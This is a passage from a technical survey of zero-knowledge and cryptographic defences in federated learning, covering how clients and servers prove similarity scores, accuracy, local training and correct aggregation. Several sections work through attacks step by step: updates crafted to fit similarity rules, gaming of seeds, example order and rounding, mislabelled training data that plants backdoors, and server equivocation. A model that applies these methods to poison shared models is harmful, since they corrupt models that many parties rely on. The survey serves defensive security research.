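Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, found the cosine awkward to prove because it involves square roots. They use the weight

$$y_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle u_i, g^*\rangle}{\langle u_i, u_i\rangle}\right)$$

and rescale the weighted sum to the length of the reference. For A, the weight is $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, and $0.5 \times (0.3, -0.1)$ is $(0.15, -0.05)$, the same as in the table. In fact $y_i u_i$ always equals FLTrust's weighted update, so only the final scaling differs. A client gains nothing by enlarging its update, because a vector ten times as long gets a tenth of the weight.

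VFEFL hides the updates with functional encryption, where a special key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Here the function is the weighted sum. For each coordinate, everyone derives two public group elements $a$ and $b$ from a hash, and client $i$ encrypts its number $x_i$ with its secret key $s_i$ as $a^{s_i} b^{x_i}$. Let A and B have the secret keys 20 and 45, the encoded first coordinates 3 and 1, and the weights 0.5 and 0.8, encoded as 5 and 8. The server computes

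$$(a^{20} b^{3})^{5}\,(a^{45} b^{1})^{8} = a^{460}\, b^{23} = a^{56}\, b^{23}.$$

The clients send key shares that together let the server remove $a^{56}$ but do not reveal any single key. The server then searches for 23 as before and decodes it to 0.23. Each client proves that its weight follows from its encrypted update and that its key share matches the weight. The server learns all the weights, which Cai and colleagues consider a negligible leak.

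This design works with one server, but the server has to do a lot of computation. In one round of training on handwritten digits, a laptop took 594 seconds to verify the clients' ciphertexts and 1,015 seconds to combine them.

Cai and colleagues also bound the damage that any number of malicious clients can do. They prove that the distance between the trained model and the best possible model $w^{\text{opt}}$ stays below a limit that approaches $2\|w^{\text{opt}}\|$ as training continues. This guarantee is too weak to be useful, because a model with every parameter set to zero is only $\|w^{\text{opt}}\|$ away from the best one. The proof also assumes that the loss function has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks, and that the clients' data come from the same distribution as the reference data.

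### Selecting clients by their similarity

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin et al., 2025) presents Veri-CS-FL, in which the server sends clients a benchmark model trained on clean data. Each client trains its own model and proves its cosine similarity to the benchmark, together with a hash of the model. The server selects the clients with the highest similarity, and only those upload their models. A proof and a hash take about 160 bytes, so the other clients avoid almost all of the upload. But the selected clients send their models unencrypted, so the scheme does not replace secure aggregation.

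It also compares whole models instead of updates, which makes the scores much less informative. If the current model is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the reference update is $(0.2, 0.1)$, the benchmark is $(0.7, -0.1)$. A client that does not train gets 0.97. A's model gets 0.98 and honest C's gets 0.99, although C's update is at a right angle to the reference. In a large network, one round changes the parameters only slightly, so nearly all clients would score close to 1. VFEFL's formulas, as written, also use whole models, so they share this weakness.

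A client can submit the benchmark as its own update, score exactly 1, and reach the top of the ranking without any training, although Wang and colleagues argue that the proof stops free-riders. Submitting the reference also earns the highest possible score in ByzSFL, which likewise sends it to the clients. Wang and colleagues assume that a separate proof guarantees honest training, and such a proof would be necessary to stop free-riders.

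### Proofs of accuracy

A third kind of rule requires the new model to perform well on a test set $D$, either with a loss below a threshold,

$$L(w_t + u;\, D) \le \tau,$$

or with a high enough share of correct answers. Take the earlier model that predicts $w \cdot x$, with current parameters $(0.5, -0.2)$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. Let the only test example be $x = (1, 1)$ with the correct answer $y = 0.5$, and let $\tau = 0.01$. With A's update the model predicts 0.5 and has no loss. With C's $(-4.0, 3.0)$ it predicts $-0.7$ and its loss is 0.72, so C fails.

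If the test set is public, C can design its update to pass the test. The update $(-4.0, 4.2)$ is even longer, but the model then predicts exactly 0.5 and passes. More test examples rule out more such updates, but they don't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) adds that a fixed public set covers only a limited variety of data, and that a client's changing results on it can leak information about its training data. Its system replaces the central server with a shared ledger. Each client tests its model on a private batch of its own data, commits to the model and the batch, and publishes the predictions and the loss with a SNARK proving that they are correct. Other clients prefer to build on models with low losses.

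With a private test set, as with PoCoFL's loss policy, C can choose data that suit its model. ZK-HybridFL does not prevent this, because clients commit to the test batch only after training. It also publishes the models, so it protects the test data but leaves the updates open to the reconstruction attacks from the first section.

As under that policy, a client can pass without contributing anything. Taherpour and Wang call it a stealth attack when a client submits a tiny update or one that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and they add proofs against it. Requiring a minimum length would catch tiny updates, but random noise that is long enough would pass. Requiring the network's internal outputs to change makes it harder to pass with noise that has no effect, but it does not show that the change is an improvement.

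Commey and colleagues use a similar proof only to show that a model's loss on a client's own data is below a threshold. This lets the server evaluate the model without collecting exact losses, which may be sensitive. They tested the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and physical activities.

### Which attacks the designers tested

| System | Attacks | Malicious clients | Accuracy | Cost |
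|---|---|---|---|---|
| zPROBE | Reversed, scaled and shifted updates | 25% | Digits: 10–11% without the defence, within 0.6% of normal with it. CIFAR-10: 45–90% below normal without it, 3–7% below with it | 0.46 s per client for 273,000 parameters, compared with 0.23 s for secure aggregation alone |
| VFEFL | Random models, scaled random models, sabotage optimised against the rule, flipped labels | 20%, or 10% for flipped labels | Digits: close to 99% without attacks. Random models reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% | About 27 minutes of server time per round |
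| Veri-CS-FL | None, only honest clients with noisy data | 0% | Digits: over 90% with the best 4 of 20 clients, less when all 20 took part | 160 bytes per client before selection |
| ByzSFL | None | – | – | 84 s per client to encrypt and prove 304,000 parameters |

The evidence is best for zPROBE and VFEFL, and it mainly concerns sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a norm bound already handles sabotage well when 1% of clients are malicious, so these rules are most useful when attackers make up a much larger share. None of the tests includes backdoors on rare inputs or with an optimised trigger, which norm bounds fail to stop. Ghodsi and colleagues describe RoFL as a defence against backdoors and their own system, zPROBE, as a defence against loss of accuracy.

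Fan and colleagues base their confidence in ByzSFL on FLTrust, which they say can withstand more than 90% malicious clients. That result applies to ByzSFL only if its proofs enforce FLTrust exactly.

### Honest clients with unusual data

All these comparisons put honest clients with unusual data at a disadvantage. In zPROBE, the server can adjust $\eta$ so that it accepts no more clients than it believes to be honest. If the server allows for 25% attackers among 50 clients, it accepts at most 37. In a round without attackers, it would still reject at least 13 honest clients, probably those with the most unusual data.

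Ghodsi and colleagues respond by testing zPROBE with the digits spread unevenly across 25 clients. Its accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 99.0% for an even spread. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, fell from 91.6% to 53.1%, and a coordinate-wise median fell from 91.9% to 78.6%. But zPROBE also beat plain averaging by about six percentage points with either spread. Plain averaging did well enough to suggest that there were no attackers, in which case rejecting clients should hardly help. The training runs probably differed in other ways, so zPROBE's drop of 0.4 points is better evidence than the comparison with other methods.

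Wang and colleagues reply that honest updates generally point in roughly the same direction as the reference, even if they contain unique features, and that choosing the best few clients is more flexible than a fixed threshold. Their claim about direction is plausible when the clients' data differ moderately. But choosing the best few does not help the hospital whose patients differ most from the rest, because it comes last in every ranking. In their test with handwriting from different people, the model learned faster when clients were selected by similarity than when they were selected at random, but they measured the global model's overall accuracy, not its accuracy for unusual writers.

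The choice of reference data therefore determines which clients' data influence the model. Wang and colleagues used 400 examples drawn from the whole dataset, which a real server would not have. Fan and colleagues suggest public or demonstration data that represent the clients' data well. Such data exist for handwritten digits, but hospitals often turn to federated learning because no representative collection is available. zPROBE needs no reference data, but it must assume that most clients are honest.

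### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows the reference can submit a harmful update that still has a high cosine similarity to it. If $g^* = (0.2, 0.1)$, the attacker can add the harmful vector $(-0.1, 0.2)$ to it and submit $(0.1, 0.3)$, which scores 0.71, the same as A's honest update. Fan and colleagues argue that a client who submits an arbitrary update will have a low cosine similarity and hence almost no influence, which is true of a random vector but not of one chosen this way.

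In general, an update with score $T$ contributes a vector of length $T\|g^*\|$ before the final scaling, and the part at a right angle to the reference has length

$$T\sqrt{1 - T^2}\;\|g^*\|.$$

This is largest at $T \approx 0.71$, where it equals half the length of the reference. The rule therefore prevents an attacker from pushing against the reference, but still allows a limited push in any direction perpendicular to it. A backdoor may need only one such direction, and a model with a million parameters has 999,999 independent ones.

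The attacker can also get more weight than any one honest client, since honest clients' updates vary with their data. If nine honest clients score 0.1 each and the attacker scores 0.71, the attacker gets 44% of the total weight.

In VFEFL's test against optimised sabotage, the model stayed accurate with 20% malicious clients, which is encouraging. The comparison by Su and colleagues is less encouraging, because EIFFeL's limit on the distance from a reference gradient did hardly better than a plain L2 limit, though both limits were loose.

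Such attacks would be harder if clients had to commit to their updates before seeing the reference, as they do in zPROBE. ByzSFL, VFEFL and Veri-CS-FL all send out the reference first. Clients that committed first could not copy the reference or fit their updates to it exactly, though an attacker could still estimate it from the model's recent changes. Committing first would also help with test sets, provided that the server had fresh examples for every round.

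## Proving that an update came from local training

An attacker who knows an acceptance rule can search for a harmful update that satisfies it. If the client must prove that the prescribed training produced its update, the attacker can only tamper with the training inputs. The proof also rules out the shortcuts that Taherpour and Wang describe, such as reposting an old model with a tiny change or taking a single gradient step instead of the prescribed full pass over the data.

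Let $C_D$ be the client's commitment to its dataset $D$, and $C_\Delta$ its commitment to its update $\Delta$. The client proves that it knows $D$, $\Delta$ and two random numbers $r$ and $s$ for which

$$C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; r), \qquad C_\Delta = \mathrm{Com}(\Delta; s), \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D; \Pi, \xi_t).$$

The verifier knows both commitments, the starting model $w_t$, the training rule $\Pi$ and a seed $\xi_t$ that determines every random choice. As with a norm bound, the server must also make sure that the update it aggregates is the one committed to in $C_\Delta$.

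### What the rule must settle in advance

According to Su and colleagues, the rule has to specify the training algorithm and its settings, the model, the optimiser, how the data is processed and the source of randomness. If it leaves anything unspecified, the client can choose whatever suits it and still give a valid proof.

Take the order of the examples. In the earlier model that predicts $w \cdot x$, with a learning rate of 0.1, suppose C has committed to two conflicting measurements. Both have the input $(1, 0)$, but one has the answer 1.5 and the other $-0.5$. A step on the 1.5 changes the first parameter from $w_1$ to $0.9w_1 + 0.15$, and a step on the $-0.5$ changes it to $0.9w_1 - 0.05$. After ten steps from 0.5, the result depends on the order:

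| Examples used | First parameter |
|---|---|
| Alternating, starting with the 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Alternating, starting with the −0.5 | 0.53 |
| Only the 1.5 | 1.15 |

Each of these steps is correct training on committed data. If C can choose the order, it can decide whether the parameter rises or falls. If it can also choose how often to use each example, it can more than double the parameter.

Random seeds cause the same problem. Training often uses a seed to shuffle the data, alter images or switch off parts of the network. A client that tries a thousand seeds can submit whichever correct update it prefers. The server should therefore announce the seed only after the client has committed to its data. Using a hash of the client's own commitment as the seed would not work, because the client could keep changing $r$ until it got a seed it liked.

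Many optimisers also keep state between steps. With momentum, for example, each step adds a fraction of the previous one, say 0.9. If a client can claim any previous step, it can claim $(-4.4, 3.3)$, and correct training will then move the model by roughly $(-4.0, 3.0)$. To prevent this, the client must commit to the optimiser's state as well.

Rounding is easy to get wrong. With a scale of 10, multiplying 0.3 by 0.7 gives $3 \times 7 = 21$ at a scale of 100, so the client must divide by 10 and drop the remainder. A circuit can't do this directly, so the client supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $m$ and proves that $10q + m = 21$. The correct values are $q = 2$ and $m = 1$. But if the circuit works modulo 101, a client can also claim $q = 40$ and $m = 25$, because $425 \equiv 21$, or $q = 93$ and $m = 0$, because $930 \equiv 21$. The circuit must therefore also check that the remainder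 is between 0 and 9 and that the quotient is small.

The rule must also specify which way to round. Suppose a model has a million parameters stored to six decimal places, and the client may round each one up or down. The client can then shift the model by up to $\sqrt{10^6} \times 10^{-6} = 0.001$ per step in a direction of its choice. Over a thousand steps, these shifts could add up to 1.

### PZKP-FL: one small circuit, used many times

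A single circuit for a whole training run quickly becomes too large to build. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that even a small classifier of iris flowers, trained on 75 examples, would need at least 30 TiB of memory and nearly 1,000 days just for the setup. Training repeats the same calculation, so in the paper's system, PZKP-FL, the server builds a circuit for one piece of the training and the client reuses it, with a separate Groth16 proof for each piece.

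The client must also show that each piece starts with the parameters the previous piece produced. It can't publish those parameters, because they could reveal its data, so it adds a random number to each. Suppose a parameter is 57 after the first piece. The client adds 30 and publishes 87. To check a Groth16 proof, a verifier normally raises a public group element $v_1$ to the power of the parameter and multiplies the result by another element, $v_0$. The client replaces $v_0$ by $v_0 v_1^{-30}$, which cancels the noise:

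$$v_0 v_1^{-30} \cdot v_1^{87} = v_0 v_1^{57}.$$

The client then proves that it knows the noise value, 30, and that it added the same 30 to the output of the first piece and the input of the second. To continue from 20 instead of 57, the client would have to either publish 50, which doesn't match the first piece's 87 (57 + 30), or change the noise to 67, which the proof would expose.

These links connect the parameters but not the data. The data are a private input to each piece, and Xing and colleagues aim only to show that the client computed its parameters from some local data. A client can therefore invent new examples for every piece, like the made-up example that produced $(-4.0, 3.0)$ earlier. This gap matters less for the lazy clients that Xing and colleagues consider than it would for destructive ones. A lazy client saves little work by skipping the training, because it must still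 produce the proofs.

The proofs take a long time even for tiny models:

| | Iris classifier | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 75 | 90 |
| Passes over the data | 1,200 | 500 |
| One piece | One example in one pass | One pass |
| Number of proofs | 90,000 | 500 |
| Time per proof | 90 s | 50 s |
| All proofs, one after another | 94 days | 7 hours |
| Verification, one after another | 27 days | 13 minutes |

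Xing and colleagues report a running time of less than about one minute when the work runs in parallel. Reaching that takes 500 processors for the house-price data, and the iris data would take a minute and a half even with 90,000. Longer pieces reduce the total work slightly. With ten passes per piece, proving takes 44 seconds per pass instead of 51, but the setup takes ten times as long.

The iris classifier in PZKP-FL uses the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The circuit replaces the exponential in the sigmoid with a polynomial of degree five. For an input of 3, the sigmoid is 0.95, but the approximation gives 2.86, and the proof would certify that value. The iris accuracy stayed at 96%, so large inputs may not have occurred there, but other data could easily produce them.

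The second concern is privacy. For the final sum, each client publishes $g^{a}$ for every parameter $a$ of its model, without the random number that makes a Pedersen commitment hiding. The experiments scale parameters by ten million, so a parameter between $-10$ and 10 has only 200 million possible values. The server can find the parameter by searching these values, just as RoFL's server finds a sum.

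Finally, the server runs Groth16's trusted setup, so it could forge proofs for clients that don't exist, even though the scheme is supposed to protect clients from an unreliable server.

### Federify: a model that needs no gradients

Training is much easier to prove when the model is simple. *Federify* (Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which describes each class by the mean and standard deviation of every feature. With $N$ classes and $M$ features it has $2MN$ parameters, so a model that classifies three species of iris from four measurements has 24. To classify a new flower, it picks the species whose means and standard deviations make the measurements most likely.

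Training takes a single pass over the data. If a client's petals measure 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, their sum is 15 and the sum of their squares is 77, so the mean is 5 and the variance is $77/3 - 25 \approx 0.67$. A proof needs about one squaring per measurement, or 4,000 for a thousand flowers with four measurements each, plus a few divisions at the end. The client has no starting model, learning rate, seed or batch order to manipulate.

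Clients encrypt their parameters under a key that several parties share, so no single party can decrypt them. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) checks the proofs and adds the encrypted parameters together. Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues say their proofs prevent model poisoning by rejecting outlier data. But a client can still mislabel flowers of one species as a similar species without any measurement looking unusual.

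### ZKSL: a proof for every layer

*ZKSL*, a system that Zheng, Wei and colleagues presented in February 2026, proves the training of neural networks. It is designed for vertical federated learning, which differs from the arrangement in the rest of this report because the parties hold different features of the same users. For example, a bank may know people's deposits, a tax office may know their income, and a lender may know which of them failed to repay a loan. Each data holder runs its features through its own layers of the network and sends the results to the lender. The lender combines them, runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the true answer and returns gradients. Nobody averages updates, but a client in ordinary federated learning could prove its training steps in the same way.

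PZKP-FL divides training into successive steps, whereas ZKSL divides each step into layers. Suppose the first layer doubles its input and the second adds 5. For an input of 3, the party commits to 3, 6 and 11. One proof shows that the first layer turns 3 into 6, and another shows that the second layer turns 6 into 11. The verifier checks that both proofs use the same commitment to 6. The party knows all three values once it has run the network, so it can produce the proofs in parallel.

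Linking layers this way requires many commitments, and computing a hash for each one inside the circuit would add a lot of work. ZKSL uses the proof system PLONK, which arranges all the values of a calculation in a table and commits to its columns anyway. Zheng and colleagues put the private values and parameters in a separate column, whose commitment can also serve as the link.

ZKSL also speeds up proofs for data such as postcodes, which enter the network through a table with one row of numbers per code. The usual proof involves multiplications with the whole table. ZKSL instead uses random multipliers to combine each row into a single number, then looks up that number. With the multipliers $(3, 1, 4)$, the row $(2, 5, 1)$ becomes 15. A party that knew the multipliers in advance could substitute a false row such as $(3, 2, 1)$, which also becomes 15, so it must commit to its table before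 anyone draws them. With a table of 20,000 rows and a batch of 64, this method reduced the proving time from 38.9 seconds to 2.6 seconds.

To avoid waiting for proofs, a party sends its result and commitment straight away and supplies the proof within the next $K$ rounds. If a proof fails, all parties roll back by up to $K$ rounds. For a small image classifier, a round took 2.75 seconds when the parties waited for each proof, 1.39 seconds with $K = 1$ and 1.27 seconds with $K = 2$.

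As with RoFL's postponed checks, the parties act on values before they are proven. Rolling back restores the model, but a malicious party keeps anything it has learned from the answers to its false values. Zheng and colleagues leave such privacy attacks to other defences. A party could also stall training by repeatedly sending false proofs. The others would know which party was responsible, but if it were the only bank, excluding it would mean losing its data about every user.

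The proving times below are totals across all parties for one training step, on either a 32-core processor or a machine with eight RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| Network | Parameters | Processor | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | 61,500 | 13.9 s | 2.4 s |
| AlexNet (small photographs) | 500,000 | 103 s | 12.3 s |
| VGG11 (small photographs) | 1.4 million | 101 s | 10.9 s |
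| DeepFM (loan defaults) | 400,000 | 33 s | 4 s |

These are small networks even by the standards of their names. The original AlexNet, from 2012, has about 60 million parameters.

Zheng and colleagues also compared ZKSL with KAIZEN, a 2024 system for proving training on a single machine. For LeNet, ZKSL was ten times as fast with a batch of two examples, but less than four times as fast with a batch of eight. Its advantage would probably shrink further with the larger batches common in practice.

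The paper's formal definition accepts a result if some random choices would have produced it from the committed data, so a party may still be able to pick a convenient batch. In practice, the parties must agree on which users make up each batch, because they have to combine data about the same people. The proof should refer to that agreed list.

### What one local epoch would take

Su and colleagues extrapolated ZKSL's timings to 5,000 gradients, each computed from one example, for a LeNet with 61,700 parameters. They estimated that proving them on eight graphics cards would take 12,190 seconds, or about 2.4 seconds per gradient. In ordinary federated learning, a client that makes five passes over 1,000 examples computes the same number of gradients in a single round, and would need almost three and a half hours to prove them on that hardware.

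One pass over the data, or epoch, would take about 41 minutes. This estimate assumes that the client does the work of both ZKSL parties, that the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that each timing covers only one example. It excludes training, communication and any proof that the examples belong to the committed dataset.

The last assumption is uncertain. On a single machine, a batch of two took 11.9 seconds without graphics cards, which is close to the 13.9 seconds in the table. If the table's timings also cover two examples, the epoch's time would halve:

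| Basis for the estimate | One epoch of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Graphics cards, 2.4 s for two examples | 20 minutes |
| Graphics cards, 2.4 s per example | 41 minutes |
| Processor, 49.1 s for eight examples | 1.7 hours |
| Processor, 13.9 s per example | 3.9 hours |

The processor needed about six seconds per example whether the batch held two, four or eight, so larger batches barely help. By comparison, a RiseFL client took 4.5 seconds on a laptop to prove a norm bound for a larger model, with 100,000 parameters. At 10.9 seconds per example, an epoch for the VGG11 network would take three hours even with the graphics cards.

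### ZORRO: proving that a client ran a defence

A client can avoid most of this work if it proves only that it checked its model after training. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) does this for split learning, in which each client holds the first and last layers of a network and a server holds the rest. The clients take turns, and each passes its layers to the next, so a malicious client can pass on a backdoor.

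In ZORRO, clients pass on several recent versions of these layers, with a mark on the most trustworthy one. The next client proceeds as follows:

1. It trains from the marked version and adds the result to the list.
2. It gives every version a score for signs of poisoning.
3. It removes the version with the worst score and marks the best remaining one.
4. It proves that it followed this procedure, without revealing the layers to the server.

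The score comes from a frequency analysis, which treats a list of parameters like a sound wave. The list $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ contains only the lowest frequency, while $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ consists mostly of high ones. Sheybani and colleagues found that backdoors leave recognisable traces in these frequencies. Backdoors succeeded less than 6% of the time in their tests, which included attackers who knew about the defence.

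With a million parameters on the client's side, ZORRO added less than ten seconds. The proving time does not depend on how many examples the client trained on or how many times it used them, since the client proves nothing about its training. A client can add any layers that score well, so ZORRO's protection is only as good as its detection method. Attackers may eventually find a backdoor that this method misses, just as they have found backdoors that stay within norm bounds.

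The proofs are fast partly because they use secret tags like those in zPROBE, but the tags prevent an outside auditor from relying on the proofs. Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the server does not collude with clients, because it has a reputation to lose.

### OPFL: repeating a random sample of the training

Su and colleagues do away with proofs of training altogether. In their system, OPFL, a committee repeats some of the clients' training steps under secure multi-party computation. The committee members hold secret shares of the data and calculate on those shares, much as ELSA's servers square a shared number. None of them sees the data. The procedure has four steps:

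1. Before training begins, each client pays a deposit and commits to the sequence of examples it will use.
2. In each round, it trains as usual, publishes a hash of its gradient together with a random number, and shares the gradient among the committee members.
3. The committee checks the gradient against the hash and then decides at random whether to audit it. For an audit, the client also shares the examples, and the committee repeats the step.
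4. If the two gradients differ too much, the committee rejects the update and the client loses its deposit.

This design fixes the data and the batch order before the client sees the models it will train. It assumes that each client takes one training step per round. With several steps, the client would also have to commit to the model after each one. Auditing only a small sample of the steps would then be risky, because a single false step could change the model arbitrarily, and an audit of 1% of the steps would miss it 99% of the time.

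Even honest gradients don't match exactly, because graphics cards and the committee's protocol round differently. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and adds 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04. From left to right, it rounds 1.04 to 1.0 twice and ends with 1.0. From right to left, it first gets 0.08 and then rounds 1.08 to 1.1. OPFL therefore measures the differences in 100 honest training steps, including the largest difference and 21 percentiles. It multiplies the highest values by a safety factor, such as 3 or 4, to set its limits.

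In tests with the language model BERT, 100 steps were enough to avoid rejecting any honest gradients, even with longer texts, another dataset and different graphics cards. With only 20 steps, the committee would have rejected 32.4% of honest gradients on the longer texts. Since a rejected client loses its deposit, an operator needs to repeat this test whenever the model, data or hardware changes.

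The chance of catching a client that skips its training in $n$ rounds is $1 - (1-p)^n$ if the committee audits each gradient with probability $p$. For 100 skipped rounds and an audit rate of 1%, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%:

| Audit rate | Time for 5,000 gradients | 100 skipped rounds | 5 false gradients | 1 false gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,920 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
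| 10% | 192 s | over 99.9% | 41% | 10% |
| 5% | 96 s | 99.4% | 23% | 5% |
| 1% | 19 s | 63% | 4.9% | 1% |

Su and colleagues calculate that OPFL with a 1% audit rate is 625 times as fast as ZKSL. Most of that speedup comes from checking fewer gradients, since repeating every step would be only about six times as fast as ZKSL. A server could also ask for ZKSL proofs of a random 1% of the gradients, which would take about 122 seconds instead of 12,190.

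They also note that the timings come from different hardware and leave out communication and commitments. The omission matters because the committee must check every gradient against its hash, even the ones it doesn't audit. Only about 0.3 seconds of the reported times is independent of the audit rate, which is far too little to hash 5,000 gradients under multi-party computation.

The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If skipping 100 rounds saves a client work worth \$1, Su and colleagues set the deposit at

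$$\frac{1.1}{0.634 - 0.01} \approx 1.76 \text{ dollars},$$

where 0.634 is the chance of being caught, 0.01 allows for an honest client's risk of losing its deposit by mistake, and the factor 1.1 is a margin. At an audit rate of 10%, \$1.11 is enough.

These amounts deter laziness, but they're far too small to deter an attacker who expects a larger reward. An attacker like the one in *DOPA*, who expects to take part in only five rounds, has a 4.9% chance of being caught at an audit rate of 1%. If the backdoor is worth \$10,000, the same formula requires a deposit of about \$282,000, which hardly any app could demand from its users. Su and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour can bring benefits beyond saved work, and recommend setting the deposit conservatively.

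An unaudited gradient can also be any size. At an audit rate of 1%, a client that submits an enormous gradient has a 99% chance of replacing the model in a single round. A norm bound would prevent this, and the committee could check it because it already holds shares of every gradient.

If clients that disconnect during an audit keep their deposits, a cheater can escape by disconnecting whenever the committee picks it, but taking the deposits would penalise honest clients for a bad connection. OPFL therefore suits a few organisations with reliable servers better than a large number of phones. The committee members also have to follow the protocol, because a dishonest committee could take an honest client's deposit.

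### Correct training on bad data

None of these methods detects a client that follows the training rule on harmful data. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish verifiability, which means that a result is consistent with the prescribed computation, from model quality. A verified update can still make the model worse, even if the client must commit to its data before the first round and the training rule leaves it no choices.

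Suppose C wants to turn the earlier model $(0.5, -0.2)$ into the harmful model $(-3.5, 2.8)$. It commits to two examples, the input $(3, 0)$ with the answer $-10.5$ and the input $(0, 3)$ with the answer $8.4$. These are the answers the harmful model would give. With a learning rate of 0.1, one pass over the two examples changes the parameters by

$$0.1 \times (-10.5 - 1.5) \times 3 = -3.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (8.4 + 0.6) \times 3 = 2.7.$$

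Training on the same two examples removes 90% of the distance to the harmful model from any starting point, so C doesn't need to know the current model when it commits. Its proof of training is valid every time.

The tests of OPFL show the same limit. In one attack, the client replaced the correct labels and submitted the resulting gradient. OPFL detected every such gradient because the committee repeated the training step with the labels the client had committed to. If the client had changed the labels before committing to them, the gradients would have matched and OPFL would not have detected the attack.

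A norm bound still helps here, since an update of $(-3.6, 2.7)$ has length 4.5. But attackers who train on mislabelled data can plant backdoors on rare inputs even under a bound, as the experiments with barred sevens and aeroplanes showed. Zero-knowledge proofs of training do not stop these backdoors.

### What signed data would add

Zheng and colleagues assume that each party obtains its data through a trusted process, such as an audited pipeline, before committing to it. One way to do this is to have the source of each record sign it. For example, a laboratory analyser could sign a blood test, or a bank could sign a customer's account history. The client would then prove that every example in its committed dataset carries a valid signature from an approved source.

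The signatures need to be checked inside the proof. To check one openly, the server would need to see the record it covers, and the certificate could reveal which device produced that record. Checking thousands of signatures in a circuit would add a lot of work, but the source could instead sign a single commitment to the whole dataset. The client would then need to prove that it trained only on that dataset.

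With signed data, C could no longer invent its two examples. A hospital could not make up patients or alter their test results, and a free-rider would need access to real data. The signature must cover the label too. If the analyser signs the blood test but the hospital adds the diagnosis afterwards, a dishonest employee can still change every diagnosis, so the doctor would have to sign each one.

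A client can also mislead by choosing among genuine records. C can commit to only the 1.5 from the two conflicting measurements at the start of this section and omit the $-0.5$, and the signature on the 1.5 is still valid. It could also use the same record a thousand times. To prevent both, the source must number its records or sign the complete list, and the proof must show that the client used each record exactly as often as the rule prescribes.

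Even complete and authentic data can be harmful. A keyboard app can sign what a user types, but a user who wants the model to suggest a particular phrase can type it over and over. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a manipulated picture on a screen. Signed data are therefore most useful when the source has no interest in the model and the client cannot control what the source records.

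## Proving that the server combined the updates correctly

Even if every client trains honestly on signed data, the server can turn their updates into a bad model. The client proofs described so far do not prevent this.

### What a dishonest server can do

In the running example, A, B and C submit $(0.3, -0.1)$, $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(-0.1, 0.2)$, and the correct average is $(0.1, 0.1)$. A dishonest server has several ways to cheat:

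- If it drops A, the average becomes $(0.0, 0.2)$.
- If it replaces C's update with $(-4.0, 3.0)$, the average becomes about $(-1.2, 1.03)$.
- If it invents a client D with the update $(1.7, -2.3)$, the average of the four is $(0.5, -0.5)$. By choosing D's update, the server can produce any average it likes.
- It can send different models to different clients, which is called equivocation.

Equivocation threatens privacy as well as the model. Suppose the server sends A and C a model whose first-layer biases are so low that no input activates any neuron in that layer, which makes their gradients for it zero. If B receives a working model, the sum for that layer is just B's update, and secure aggregation no longer hides it.

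Testing the finished model won't reliably expose such a server. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor no efficient test can detect. They conclude that clients need evidence of how the server produced the model.

### Checking a sum with commitments

If the server only adds up the updates, the clients' commitments are enough to check its work. In the first section, the commitments to the three first coordinates multiplied to

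$$g^{3}h^{20} \cdot g^{1}h^{45} \cdot g^{100}h^{70} = g^{3}h^{34}.$$

The server publishes the total, 3, and the total of the random numbers, 34. Anyone can multiply the three commitments and compare the result with $g^3h^{34}$. The server can't report 5 instead, because it can't open the product to a different number.

The server doesn't need to see any client's random number. Each client can treat its random number as one more coordinate of its update and mask it like the others, so the server learns only the 34.

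Weighted averages work the same way if the weights are public. If C holds 200 examples and the others 100 each, the verifier counts C's commitment twice:

$$g^{3}h^{20} \cdot g^{1}h^{45} \cdot (g^{100}h^{70})^2 = g^{204}h^{205} = g^{2}h^{3}.$$

The 2 decodes to 0.2, and dividing by the total weight of 4 gives 0.05, the same as in the first section.

The server produces no proof. With one commitment per coordinate, checking a sum for 32 clients takes 31 multiplications per coordinate and two exponentiations. With one commitment for the whole vector, it takes 31 multiplications in total and about one exponentiation per coordinate.

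The check exposes a replaced update because the replacement does not match the client's commitment. It exposes a dropped client only if somebody notices that a commitment is missing from the list.

### zkFL: a SNARK for the sum

zkFL, a system from 2023, uses the same commitments but adds a general-purpose proof:

1. Each client trains, commits to every parameter of its update and signs the commitments. It sends them to the server together with the update itself and the random numbers.
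2. The server adds up the updates and multiplies the commitments to get a commitment to the total.
3. Using Halo2, a proof system that the cryptocurrency Zcash also uses, the server proves that it knows updates matching all the signed commitments and that the total is their sum.
4. The server sends the total to the clients, which check the proof before they continue.

In a second version, the miners who maintain a blockchain check the proof instead. If it is valid, they record a hash of the committed total, and clients look up this hash before the next round of training.

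zkFL hides each client's update from the miners and the other clients, but the server sees it in plaintext. Clients that don't trust the server with their data need another way to protect it.

For a plain sum, the proof adds little. The verifier needs all the clients' commitments as public inputs anyway, so it could multiply them itself. It should do so, because the published list of conditions doesn't require the total to match its commitment. The public inputs also contain no round number, so the server can reuse a client's old update unless the signatures cover the round number.

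The blockchain version, as described, still lets the server send different totals to different clients. The server sends each client the total and the commitment to it, but not the combined random number that opens the commitment. It can therefore send A the correct total, 3, and B a false total, 5, with the same commitment, $g^3h^{34}$, and both clients will find the right hash on the blockchain. If the server also had to send the 34, B would compute $g^5h^{34}$ and notice the mismatch.

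### What the proof costs

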